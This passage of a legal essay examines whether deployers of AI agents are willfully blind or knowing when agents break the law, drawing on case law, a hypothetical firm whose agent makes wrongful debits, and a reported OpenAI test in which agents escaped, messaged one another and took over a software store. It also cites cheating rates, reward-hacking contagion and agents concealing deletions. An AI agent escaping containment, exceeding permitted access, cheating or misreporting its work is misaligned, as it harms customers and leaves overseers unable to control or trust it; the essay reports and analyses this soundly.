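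Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. He argued that a person can believe infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there is none, and that such a person doesn't know of any infringement. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary here because a jury could treat Pentalpha's efforts to avoid proof as evidence that it actually knew.

Alito left unclear whether inaction can count as "deliberate actions", which matters for agents. The phrase suggests that a person must do something, but he cited, as consistent with his test, an appeals court decision in which an intentional failure to investigate was enough. The Seventh Circuit took a strict approach in *United States v. Macias* (2015), reversing the drug-conspiracy conviction of a bus operator who had helped move cash to Mexico and said he thought it came from illegal immigration. He had suspected a crime, but there was no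 sign that he had acted to avoid learning which one.

### Blind eyes in England and Canada

English judges speak of blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), usually called *The Star Sea*. A cargo ship caught fire in 1990, and the crew failed to put the fire out. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, the flaps that should have sealed off the fire.

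The insurers lost despite the warning from earlier fires on two other ships under the same management. Lord Clyde required "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", and the trial court had not found that the owners suspected either problem. The case note *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* reproduces a passage in which Lord Scott described blind-eye knowledge as a suspicion that certain facts may exist, combined with a decision not to take any step to confirm them.

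The suspicion must be firmly grounded and not speculative, according to *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019), a law firm's note on the Group Seven litigation. Weaker suspicions can still help to prove that someone acted dishonestly.

On paper, the English test is easier to meet than the American one. It requires a firmly grounded suspicion, which may fall short of the belief in a high probability that the American test requires. A decision to do nothing can be enough, but inaction without such a decision is not. A shipowner has blind-eye knowledge if he has reason to believe that his ship is unseaworthy and deliberately refrains from examining it, but not if he merely omits precautions, a distinction the judge drew in *The Gloria*, a 1935 shipping case.

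Canada's rule is similar. In *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher's knife. She pretended to reconcile with him and agreed to sex out of fear. He knew that she had complained to the police after a similar incident. The trial judge acquitted him of rape, finding that he honestly believed she had consented. An appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction, holding that he could not rely on that belief because he had blinded himself to the effect of his threats.

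Alexi's *Recklessness and Wilful Blindness*, a legal research note, quotes the Court's distinction between recklessness and willful blindness. A reckless person is to blame for seeing a risk and going ahead, whereas a willfully blind person is to blame for declining to inquire when he knows he has reason to. The same conduct can be both.

Canadian law treats honest belief differently from the Model Penal Code, under which a defendant who actually believes otherwise is not willfully blind. Suppose the building-materials owner has persuaded herself that the customers are mistaken. An American jury that believed her would have to find that she was not willfully blind. A Canadian court could reject the same defence if she had protected her belief by refusing to check.

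In *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada applied willful blindness to a man who had assisted a group that kidnapped, raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. Briscoe had told the others to do what they wanted but not around him, because he did not want to see anything. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge without considering willful blindness, and the Supreme Court agreed that a new trial was necessary. It stressed that failing to inquire is not enough by itself. O'Connell (2017), in *Sentencing*, quotes the Court's requirement of "an actual process of suppressing suspicion".

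### Why blindness might deserve the same blame

The usual justification is that a willfully blind person is as culpable as someone who knows. This is convincing in Pentalpha's case, because the company seems to have hidden the truth from its own lawyer so that it could later deny knowing. It is less convincing for people with other reasons not to look, and philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat them.

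David Luban, in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), distinguished foxes from ostriches. A fox plans to do wrong and arranges his ignorance as a defence. An ostrich avoids the truth because she can't face the decision it would force on her. Luban thought the fox was at least as bad as someone who acts knowingly, and that how bad the ostrich was depended partly on what she would have done if she had known.

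An owner who would have switched the agent off at once had she opened the bank statement does seem less culpable than one who would have let it keep running. But courts would struggle to apply this test, because the owner has every reason to say she would have stopped the agent, and nobody can verify that claim.

Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) considers the reasons for staying ignorant. Kennedy cited her work in his fryer dissent when he compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning that the client is lying. The second lawyer may have a respectable reason, since a client who fears what his lawyer might learn will not speak freely. Deployers can have good reasons too. An agent's logs may contain employees' medical emails, and an owner who leaves the logs unread for that reason is not trying to avoid learning about the debits.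 Her reason would be much weaker if she could ask the bank for a list of payments instead.

Douglas Husak and Craig Callender raised a different problem in a 1994 article on the "equal culpability" thesis. Even if a willfully ignorant person deserves the same punishment as someone who knows, he lacks the knowledge that the statute requires. Convicting him therefore conflicts with the principle that the law must define a crime before anyone can be punished for it. Equal blame is a reason for a legislature to change the statute, but it doesn't entitle judges to read "knows" as covering people who are equally blameworthy but don't know.

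The strongest reply, from Jewell's case, is that "knows" has never meant absolute certainty in ordinary speech or in law. This works well for someone who is 95% sure, but much less well for someone who honestly hasn't made up her mind.

Alexander Sarch defends a narrower version of equal culpability in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). In his view, a willfully ignorant person runs a risk and also breaches a duty to inform herself before acting. The two wrongs together can be as bad as acting knowingly, but only if the duty is serious enough.

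Sarch's account probably fits deployers best, because it explains why leaving a log unopened can be minor in some cases and grave in others. An owner may need only ten minutes to check an agent's payments, and the customers who are losing money cannot do it for them. However, courts do not formally apply Sarch's test, and it does not resolve Husak and Callender's objection.

In *The Ostrich Instruction* (1990), Ira Robbins argued that deliberate ignorance is a form of recklessness and that the law should treat it as one. On his view, legislators who want to punish it can define the offence to cover recklessness. Posner cited Robbins on the danger that an ostrich instruction will lead jurors to convict people who were merely negligent.

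York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010), a commentary on the Canadian case, similarly suggests that recklessness alone might have been enough to convict Briscoe. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling that a helper must know what the main offender intends to do.

Robbins' proposal would suit cases involving AI agents well, because the court would ask what risk the deployer saw and why she took it, instead of searching for a moment when she chose not to find out more. But it would work only for offences that legislators were willing to extend to recklessness. If an offence still required knowledge, a deployer who was only reckless could not be convicted of it.

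### The owner in three versions

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a general instruction to an AI agent is not evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness if the agent breaks the law in carrying it out. That is right when a firm's owner first tells her agent to collect debts owed to the firm. Once a customer has complained, the court can also consider what she did next.

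Suppose first that she **never thought of checking**. The complaints went to the inbox that the agent runs, the agent answered them, and because she heard nothing, she assumed all was well. She had no belief about wrongful debits, so she does not meet the belief condition. She would not count as willfully blind in England or Canada either, because she suspected nothing. She may well have been negligent, since a reasonable person who gives software access to customers' bank accounts checks a statement occasionally.

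Now suppose she **suspected a problem but was busy**. A customer called and she thought he was probably right, but she put off checking the records until she had finished the tax return. She may meet the belief condition, depending on how sure she was. She probably doesn't meet the avoidance condition, because her case is much like that of Janis, who could have driven past his house and did not. In England, the question would be whether she decided not to check or just hadn't got round to it.

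A two-day delay at tax time looks like the result of a busy week, but a six-week delay starts to look deliberate, particularly if she found time for easier jobs. A remark such as "don't put the bank report on my desk" could establish that it was. Recklessness is the more natural accusation because she was aware of a risk to other people's money and left the agent on. It requires no proof that she avoided anything.

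Finally, suppose that she **switched off the logs**. After two complaints, she changes a setting so that the agent no longer records its debits, and she doesn't check the bank's records either. This is the closest match to Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer, and an American court could readily find that she took a deliberate action to avoid learning. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she thought it highly probable that the agent was making wrongful debits. The timing would help, because few people with no suspicions would disable a record just after hearing that it may contain something bad.

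The order of events matters. If she had turned off the logs in January to save storage costs, and the first complaint came in March, the setting would prove little. Leaving it off after March would be more suspicious, but that would be a failure to act, which raises the question Alito left open. A good reason could also help her if it was the real one. The firm's emails to its software supplier would probably be better evidence of that than her testimony.

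### The decision of 27 June

A court could apply the same two conditions to OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June after tracing the network scanning and the exchange of messages to its agents. The court would first have to identify which fact the staff avoided learning.

The best candidate for a fact to which the deployer could have been willfully blind is the agents' takeover of the software store, which had happened the day before and which responders apparently found only on 5 July. Another is the content of the agents' messages to one another, which were available to read. The attack on Hugging Face does not qualify because it had not yet happened, so even a strong suspicion of it would have been only awareness of a risk.

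The staff's messages to one another that Saturday would be the most useful evidence for the belief condition. Someone who wrote that the agents had almost certainly taken over the store would meet the condition, while someone who thought they were seeing an untidy but normal part of a hacking test would not. Whether the staff had heard about the forbidden internet access in May would also matter, because people who knew of one escape would have had more reason to suspect another.

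For the avoidance condition, the court would need to know whether anyone proposed examining the store or reading the messages, and why it wasn't done. Not looking because it was the weekend and the matter seemed harmless would be a poor decision, perhaps a negligent one, but not avoidance. Evidence that people didn't look because they would then have to stop the test would be very damaging, as would an instruction to keep the matter out of the incident records or a decision to silence the alert.

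The public evidence contains nothing of that kind. The staff investigated the alert and discovered a good deal, so on present evidence willful blindness describes their decision poorly. They knew that agents were trying to get into the company's network and let them continue, so the better question is whether they recognised a serious risk to anyone. They may have been reckless if they did, or negligent if they did not but should have.

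The executives' case is slightly different. According to the New York Times story, they had heard months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly, but they chose to move quickly. Without better evidence, they resemble the shipowner who omitted precautions more than the one who refused an examination. Although declining to install monitoring looks like a way to avoid finding out, the reason they gave was the release schedule, and a general worry about monitoring is not the same as believing that particular agents were already breaking out.

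OpenAI's size also makes these cases hard to apply, because the person who suspected something may not have been the person who decided not to look. Jewell and Janis were individuals, and at Pentalpha the chief executive both knew about the copying and kept it from the lawyer. None of these cases shows how to combine one employee's suspicion with another's avoidance.

### When the deployer has already looked

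Willful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, so courts do not need it once a person has seen the evidence. In April 1998, Sunbeam told Pentalpha that SEB had sued over the fryers, and Pentalpha went on to sell them to two more American retailers. The Supreme Court needed willful blindness only for the period before that notice, because afterward Pentalpha could no longer claim to be unaware of the patent.

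Many deployers who ignore warnings are in Pentalpha's later position. The person behind the agent MJ Rathbun answered critics of its attack on Scott Shambaugh and kept it running, so that person knew about the attack. If the building-materials owner has read both complaints and seen her repair fail, she knows that the agent has taken money wrongly. Her responsibility for the next debit depends on how likely she thought it was and why she accepted the risk. Calling her willfully blind would help her, because her lawyer could reply that she never avoided learning the facts.

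The doctrine also misses deployers at the other extreme, who set up no monitoring and so never suspect anything. This discourages monitoring, because a company that watches its agents closely will become suspicious and must then either investigate or risk a finding of willful blindness. It can avoid that risk by never watching them, and only the law of negligence gives it a reason to start.

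## Does a known failure rate or an unread log count as knowledge?

To be willfully blind, a person must strongly suspect a particular fact and avoid confirming it. Many deployers are in a different position. Some know from published tests that their agent cheats in a small share of runs, but they don't know which ones. Others store full logs of the agent's actions that nobody reads. If either counted as knowledge, almost any business that used agents heavily would be a knowing wrongdoer, rather than just a careless one, whenever an agent broke the law.

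### What a 0.8% cheating rate means

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in a tracker it launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

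According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate Faisal mentions is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppose the building-materials firm's agent uses GPT-6.2 Astra and does 20 jobs a day, so that it completes 1,000 runs in ten working weeks. If the test rate holds and the runs are independent, each run has a 0.992 chance of being clean. The chance of at least one cheat in 1,000 runs is therefore:

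1 − 0.992^1000 ≈ 99.97%

The owner should expect about eight cases of cheating. The chance of at least one case passes 50% at the 87th run, on Friday of the first week, yet the chance that the agent cheats on any particular job is still only 1 in 125.

Under the Model Penal Code, practical certainty about a result counts as knowledge of it, and a probability of 99.97% surely qualifies. On a literal reading, the owner therefore knows that her agent will cheat, although she knows nothing about any single run.

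The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Such contagion can raise the overall rate, and it also clusters the failures. In an extreme case, the 1,000 runs would come in ten batches of 100, and either every run in a batch would cheat or none would. With the same 0.8% rate, the chance of any cheating falls to 7.7%, but if any occurred, the owner would face at least 100 cheats at once.

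The test rate may also be wrong for her office. Gray Swan designs its scenarios to measure hazards, and an agent paying invoices may have fewer chances to cheat. The 0.8% is also an average across 25 scenarios, so an agent could get the same score by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. The owner would then need to know whether that scenario resembled debt collection.

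Reward Hacking in the Wild (headed *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*) collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use, taken from users' public posts. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the successful runs, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. The owner can be fairly confident that her agent will eventually go wrong, but she can't reliably estimate how often.

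### How courts treat general knowledge

American courts have dealt with this problem mostly in cases against online businesses whose users broke the law. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller sued the auction site over counterfeit silver. Tiffany had bought samples and judged about three-quarters of them fake. The trial judge distrusted the method but accepted that a significant portion of the listings were counterfeit.

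eBay still won the main trademark claim. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that general knowledge of counterfeiting was not enough. eBay would have had to know which particular listings were infringing or would infringe, and it removed listings when Tiffany reported them. The court added that a company couldn't escape by willful blindness, but it found none.

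The same court took a similar approach in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). A US statute protects websites from copyright claims over their users' uploads unless, among other things, the site knows of infringing material and leaves it up. YouTube's staff had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that the statute required knowledge of specific infringing clips, so the estimate alone was not enough. But it sent the case back to the trial judge because internal emails discussed particular clips. In one, a founder proposed leaving up a CNN video of a space shuttle until CNN's lawyers complained. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013.

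In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided and abetted terrorism. Relatives of one victim sued after a gunman for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation, and that the companies had treated the group's members like any other users. It weighed knowledge and assistance together, so weaker evidence of one required stronger evidence of the other.

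The most recent decision is *Cox v. Sony*, from March 2026. Over about two years, music companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices linking particular subscribers' accounts to pirated music. Cox kept serving many of those subscribers, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Rejects Mere Knowledge Standard for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that an appeals court had found Cox liable for its subscribers' piracy, on the reasoning that supplying a product while knowing the recipient would use it to infringe was culpable enough.

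The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the music companies had to prove either that Cox induced the piracy or that it sold a service tailored to piracy. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed with the reasoning. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes their complaint that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability". Sotomayor would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability. She thought the claim failed here partly because the notices identified an internet connection and not the person using it.

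*Cox* limits liability more than *Tiffany* does. Under *Tiffany*, eBay could have been liable if it had known that a particular seller's listing was fake and left it up. Cox kept serving particular accounts after receiving notices about them, and that was not enough to make it liable. *Cox* is a copyright case, but the law professor Tyler Ochoa predicts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, that defendants will try to use it in trademark cases too.

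### Why a deployer is not a middleman

If *Cox* applied to deployers, the owner of the building-materials firm could read every complaint, leave the agent on, and argue that she had neither encouraged the wrongful debits nor bought a tool designed for theft. That defence would be hard to accept, because her own software was taking the money from customers' accounts.

The case fits the owner badly because other people did the wrong in all four lawsuits. The courts were deciding when a business should be responsible for what others did, such as eBay's sellers, YouTube's uploaders and Cox's subscribers. In the owner's case, no other person did the wrong, and Mukherjee and Chang note that an AI system, like an animal, can't be sued.

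The practical reasons for protecting middlemen are also weaker here. Cutting off an internet account can leave a household or university dormitory offline because of one person's piracy, but stopping its own agent would mainly inconvenience the firm. Cox also sold a connection to the public, whereas the agent sends payment orders in the firm's name and for its benefit.

*Cox* may help a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses and hears that some misuse it. It may also help a deployer whose agent takes orders from the public, if a customer tells the agent to copy a film. The deployer would have a much weaker case if the customer asked for something lawful and the agent chose an unlawful way to do it.

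### Certainty about somebody

Even if the owner counts as the person who acts, we still need to decide whether the 99.97% figure counts as knowledge. Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that statistical knowledge of harm is ordinarily much less culpable than knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person. For example, a company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some of its workers will die, but we don't usually say that it knowingly kills them. Repeating an act that is reasonable by itself doesn't make it wrong.

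This seems right, though incomplete. Otherwise, an owner who ran the agent 1,000 times would be a knowing wrongdoer, while one who took the same precautions but ran it once a week would not, even though they differ only in the size of their businesses.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, sets a similar limit in a comment on intent. It advises courts to treat near-certainty of harm as intent only when the harm threatens a particular victim or a small class of people in a limited area. General knowledge can therefore become specific as the deployer learns more. Suppose the owner discovers that wrongful debits occur nearly every Friday and have all hit one of the 12 customers who pay in instalments. She still can't name the next victim, but she now knows that the danger is concentrated in a small group rather than spread across everyone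 she deals with.

Simons' reasoning is weakest when the activity isn't worth the risk or when a simple precaution would remove most of the risk. Building skyscrapers always involves some danger, but the owner could hold each debit for a manager's approval. If she doesn't, she might be negligent, or reckless if she knew the risk. The phrase "merely statistical knowledge" is also odd when the failure rate is very high. If her agent cheated in 62.8% of its runs, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in testing, she should expect it to cheat every time she starts it.

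The old common-law rule on dogs may be a better guide than *Tiffany*. A keeper who knew that her own dog tended to bite was liable if it bit someone, however careful she had been. She didn't need to know whom it would bite next, but knowing that dogs in general sometimes bite was not enough. By the same reasoning, a deployer would need to know that her own agent tended to go wrong, but not which run would go wrong next. She would usually know this after her first confirmed complaint.

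The comparison is imperfect because the rule concerns animals, so a court could only borrow its reasoning. A published test is also harder to classify than a statistic about a breed. It is more informative because it covers the same model the owner uses, but her agent has different tools and instructions from those in the test.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company knows things only through people, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. In the United States, what an employee learns about matters within her job generally counts as the company's knowledge. If the clerk who handles complaints at the building-materials firm learns about a wrongful debit, the firm usually can't claim it didn't know just because she never told the owner. English criminal law traditionally looked only at the people who directed the company, which allowed Tesco to avoid liability in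 1971 when a shop manager was at fault. Since 2023, Parliament has extended the rule to senior managers.

An agent's own information is harder to attribute, because the law does not treat software as having a mind. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew about the other's mistake. The majority examined the state of mind of the programmer who had written that side's software. This approach made sense for a program that always did the same thing in the same conditions, but it would work badly for an AI agent, whose behaviour may surprise everyone who built it.

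Knowledge may also be scattered among several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, so if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up information and should not escape their duties by doing so.

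Critics think lawyers have read too much into the case. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the case was about an organisation that kept itself ignorant, which makes it weak support for adding up what innocent employees know. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine employees' knowledge in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it feared that doing so would turn pieces of innocent information into a guilty state of mind that nobody had.

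This dispute could matter a great deal for OpenAI, because what its staff learned in May and on 27 June may never have fully reached the leaders who handled the July response. A court might find no single person who knew enough, but if it combined what everyone knew, OpenAI would have known when the tests restarted that its agents had escaped before, exchanged messages, and attacked systems outside their task.

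The critics have the better argument when a crime requires intent, because intent is a decision and nobody can make part of a decision without knowing it. Combining what different teams knew is fairer in a civil case about whether a company should have acted, especially if the teams could easily have told each other. Even then, the combined facts would all concern the past, so they would make an attack on an outsider more foreseeable but wouldn't prove that OpenAI knew one was coming.

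### When directors get the warning

Company directors also have a personal duty to keep themselves informed. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call "red flags". Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to prove bad faith, not just poor judgement.

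Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the issue. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It would not accept that directors of a company that makes only ice cream could leave food safety entirely to managers.

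The Boeing case (2021) is closer to the problem of keeping an agent running. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a publicity and legal risk. The first crash was a red flag, and the judge ruled that the shareholders could sue over the board's response to it as well as over the lack of a monitoring system. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million.

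In 2023, a Delaware judge extended the duty to senior managers in a case about McDonald's. That could make the New York Times story about OpenAI important. If two employees did warn top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models, the executives had received the kind of report the duty covers. It isn't public whether the board heard about the warning. The warning was also much less dramatic than a plane crash, and a judge might see the executives' reply as a bad business decision made in good faith.

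Directors and managers owe this duty to the company, so the customers of the building-materials firm couldn't sue under it. But the cases establish that people at the top can be at fault for not arranging to be told. That describes many deployers better than willful blindness does, because it doesn't require anyone to have suspected anything.

### Logs that nobody opens

Agents often leave more evidence than human employees do. A typical log contains each command, each message and some of the model's written reasoning about its next step. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the collected incidents had effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the collection would probably not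 include an agent that hid the evidence well.

Some of these records are explicit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions during hacking tests and then carried them out. A prosecutor would call such a note a confession if an employee had written it, but an agent's note is only evidence of what happened and doesn't prove that any person knew. The written steps also may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

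Software can search these logs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats the rates it found as minimums because the model may have missed some cases. The American standards agency NIST gives the same caution about its own review tool. A deployer who uses such a tool and gets no alert therefore has some evidence, but not proof, that the agent behaved properly.

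An unread log isn't actual knowledge, which requires a person who is aware of the fact. But the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for transactions such as sales and cheques, has a useful rule on unread information. Under the Code, an organisation has notice from the time when the right employee would have received the information if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means keeping reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and mostly following them.

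This rule fits the complaints that the owner's agent intercepts, because the emails reached her firm and a business with sensible routines would have shown them to a person. The rule is harder to extend to internal logs, since no outsider sent them to the firm. The rule also doesn't govern criminal cases.

Regulators can often penalize a firm without deciding what it knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million over its runaway trading program because the firm's controls were inadequate. The agency did not have to decide whether Knight "knew" what was in the 97 emails that nobody acted on.

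### Measuring knowledge by the cost of finding out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a more radical approach. A company would know a fact if it could find it cheaply and accurately enough in its own systems. The idea draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it in the right way. Perrier gives every available method of finding the fact a score between 0 and 1:

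score = 1 ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The reference time is a standard chosen for the context, such as one minute. A search that takes no time and makes no mistakes scores 1. The error rate combines the chances that the search misses the right document, that an AI model misreports it, and that the final check goes wrong. If these chances are 2%, 3% and 1% and are independent, the error rate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99), or about 5.9%. The company gets the score of its best available method, and the company knows the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

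In Perrier's main example of willful blindness, a regulator tells a financial firm that certain transaction patterns often indicate attempts to evade sanctions. A compliance officer could search the firm's records for these patterns in seconds, with almost perfect accuracy. A senior manager tells staff not to run any new searches until the next scheduled audit, and the firm turns out to have processed illegal payments.

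Perrier doesn't give exact figures, so suppose the search takes five seconds and has a 1% error rate, and the reference time is 60 seconds. The speed term is 1 ÷ (1 + 5/60), or about 0.92. Multiplying it by 0.99 gives 0.91, well above the 0.7 threshold that Perrier uses in a simulation. The firm would count as able to know about the payments, and the manager's order would be evidence that it chose not to know.

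That result is sensible, but a court could reach it without the formula. The regulator's warning gave the manager a reason for suspicion, and the order was a deliberate step to avoid finding out. Under *Global-Tech*, the main point left to prove would be that the manager believed illegal payments were highly probable. The score is mainly useful for answering a manager who says that checking would have been too expensive.

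The result also depends heavily on the reference time. With a reference time of ten seconds, the same five-second search scores 0.66, and the firm no longer counts as able to know. Perrier's simulation, which compares two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents, has this problem because its figures imply a reference time of about ten seconds. On one task, both companies found the right answer, but the one that took 2.06 seconds scored 0.83 and passed, while the one that took 5.9 seconds scored 0.63 and failed, even though no court would accept that a company is ignorant of something it can look up in six seconds.

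A more basic objection is that the score doesn't depend on whether anybody had a reason to search. A company with excellent search software would "know" nearly everything in its archive, including facts nobody had thought to ask about. The search time also leaves out the time it takes to think of the right question. Once OpenAI's staff suspected that agents were leaving messages in the software store, reading them would have been quick, but it was difficult to realise what to look for.

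The measure could also reward bad systems. One simulated company used a simple keyword search, which missed documents that described price fixing as "market harmony" and similar euphemisms. The company scored zero on two of the four tasks. Perrier replies that a company can be at fault for relying on poor tools when better ones are within reach. That is reasonable, but the court would then have to decide the familiar question of whether the company took enough care.

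A single error rate can also mislead. About eight of the owner's 1,000 runs involve cheating. If an automated reviewer catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs, it will flag about 27 runs, of which only seven or eight will be real cheats. A flag alone therefore isn't knowledge that the agent cheated. But a person could probably read 27 records in an afternoon, and an owner who had already received a complaint would struggle to justify not reading them.

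Perrier's proposal works better as a way to judge excuses than as a definition of knowledge. The cheaper and more reliable a check becomes, the harder it is to defend skipping it after a warning. Many excuses about cost no longer hold now that AI models can read a year of logs overnight.

### Do published warnings put customers on notice?

Developers publish safety reports on their models, and Gray Swan publishes its results, but the owner may never have seen either. A court deciding whether she was negligent could still ask whether a reasonable business would have checked before giving an agent access to customers' bank accounts. If a reasonable business would have, she couldn't claim that cheating was unforeseeable. Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so a customer would need evidence that someone at the firm had read the warning or learned of the risk elsewhere. A warning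 posted on a website is weak evidence of that, and an email that her office manager opened is much better.

A warning that the model sometimes cheats, with no further detail, gives her only general knowledge, even if she has read it. A warning that described her situation would be much stronger. For example, a developer might warn that agents with direct-debit powers sometimes record approvals that nobody gave. An owner who received that notice and then found an approval that her manager didn't remember would have very little room for doubt.

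The warning may also never reach her, because the software company that sold her the agent may not pass on the developer's report and may change the underlying model without telling her. The company is then much better placed than she is to know what the developer said.

Developers have an interest in warning about everything, since each warning may help them blame the customer later. But American product law generally requires a warning to be clear and specific enough to act on, and a warning doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have made the product safer. A statement in the terms of service that the agent "may make mistakes" would give the owner no particular reason to check Friday's debits.

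## When does continuing to run an agent amount to endorsing what it did?

Suppose the owner of the building-materials firm now knows what her agent has done, having read both complaints, checked the ledger and seen her repair fail. She leaves the agent on because it also pays her suppliers, and on Friday it takes £2,000 from another customer who owes nothing. The customer says the owner endorsed the agent's behaviour by keeping the agent on, but she replies that its behaviour appalled her.

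They may both be right, because "endorse" has at least three meanings here. The owner approves of the first debit if she learns about it and decides the firm will stand by it. She accepts the risk of another if she realizes one may follow and keeps running the agent. She keeps the benefit if the first customer's £3,000 stays in the firm's account. If she refunds him the same day but leaves the agent on, she has accepted the risk of another debit without approving of the first or profiting from it.

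Approving of the first debit can make her responsible for it, even though she didn't know about it at the time, while accepting a risk can make her responsible only for what happens afterward.

American courts apply four sets of rules to people who carry on after a wrong: ratification, negligent retention, deliberate indifference and the rule on dangerous animals. Of these, only ratification depends on whether the person approved of what was done.

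### Approving an act after it has happened

Section 4.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law on people who act for others, gives the usual definition of ratification. It is "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", as quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018). The law then treats the act as if whoever affirmed it had authorised it from the start. For example, a shopkeeper ratifies a discount if she honours it even though her clerk had no authority to offer it. She doesn't have to say that she approves, as long as her conduct justifies a reasonable assumption that she does.

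Under section 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts and didn't realise this. But an owner who realises that she knows only some of the facts and approves anyway takes the risk that the rest are worse.

The American Law Institute's article describes a case in which a consumer sued five companies for ratifying a sender's unlawful text-message advertisement. Four won because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the sender but also won, because it didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

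The approval must also be specific. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that open-ended consent is ineffective and that ambiguity weighs against ratification. If the owner told her staff that the agent was doing a great job, that would not ratify a debit she hadn't heard about.

### Does keeping a wrongdoer show approval?

Employers rarely say they approve of an employee's assault, so injured people usually point out that the employer continued to employ the attacker. In California, this can be evidence that the employer ratified the assault, but it is often not enough by itself.

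In *C. R. v. Tenet Healthcare Corporation* (2009), a patient alleged that a nursing assistant had molested her. She also alleged that other patients had complained about him, and that the hospital had refused to investigate, left him alone with women and destroyed or altered records to conceal the abuse. The trial judge dismissed her claim, but the California Court of Appeal revived it, holding that she had alleged enough to claim ratification. She had not yet proved her allegations, so the decision is only a guide to what a plaintiff has to allege.

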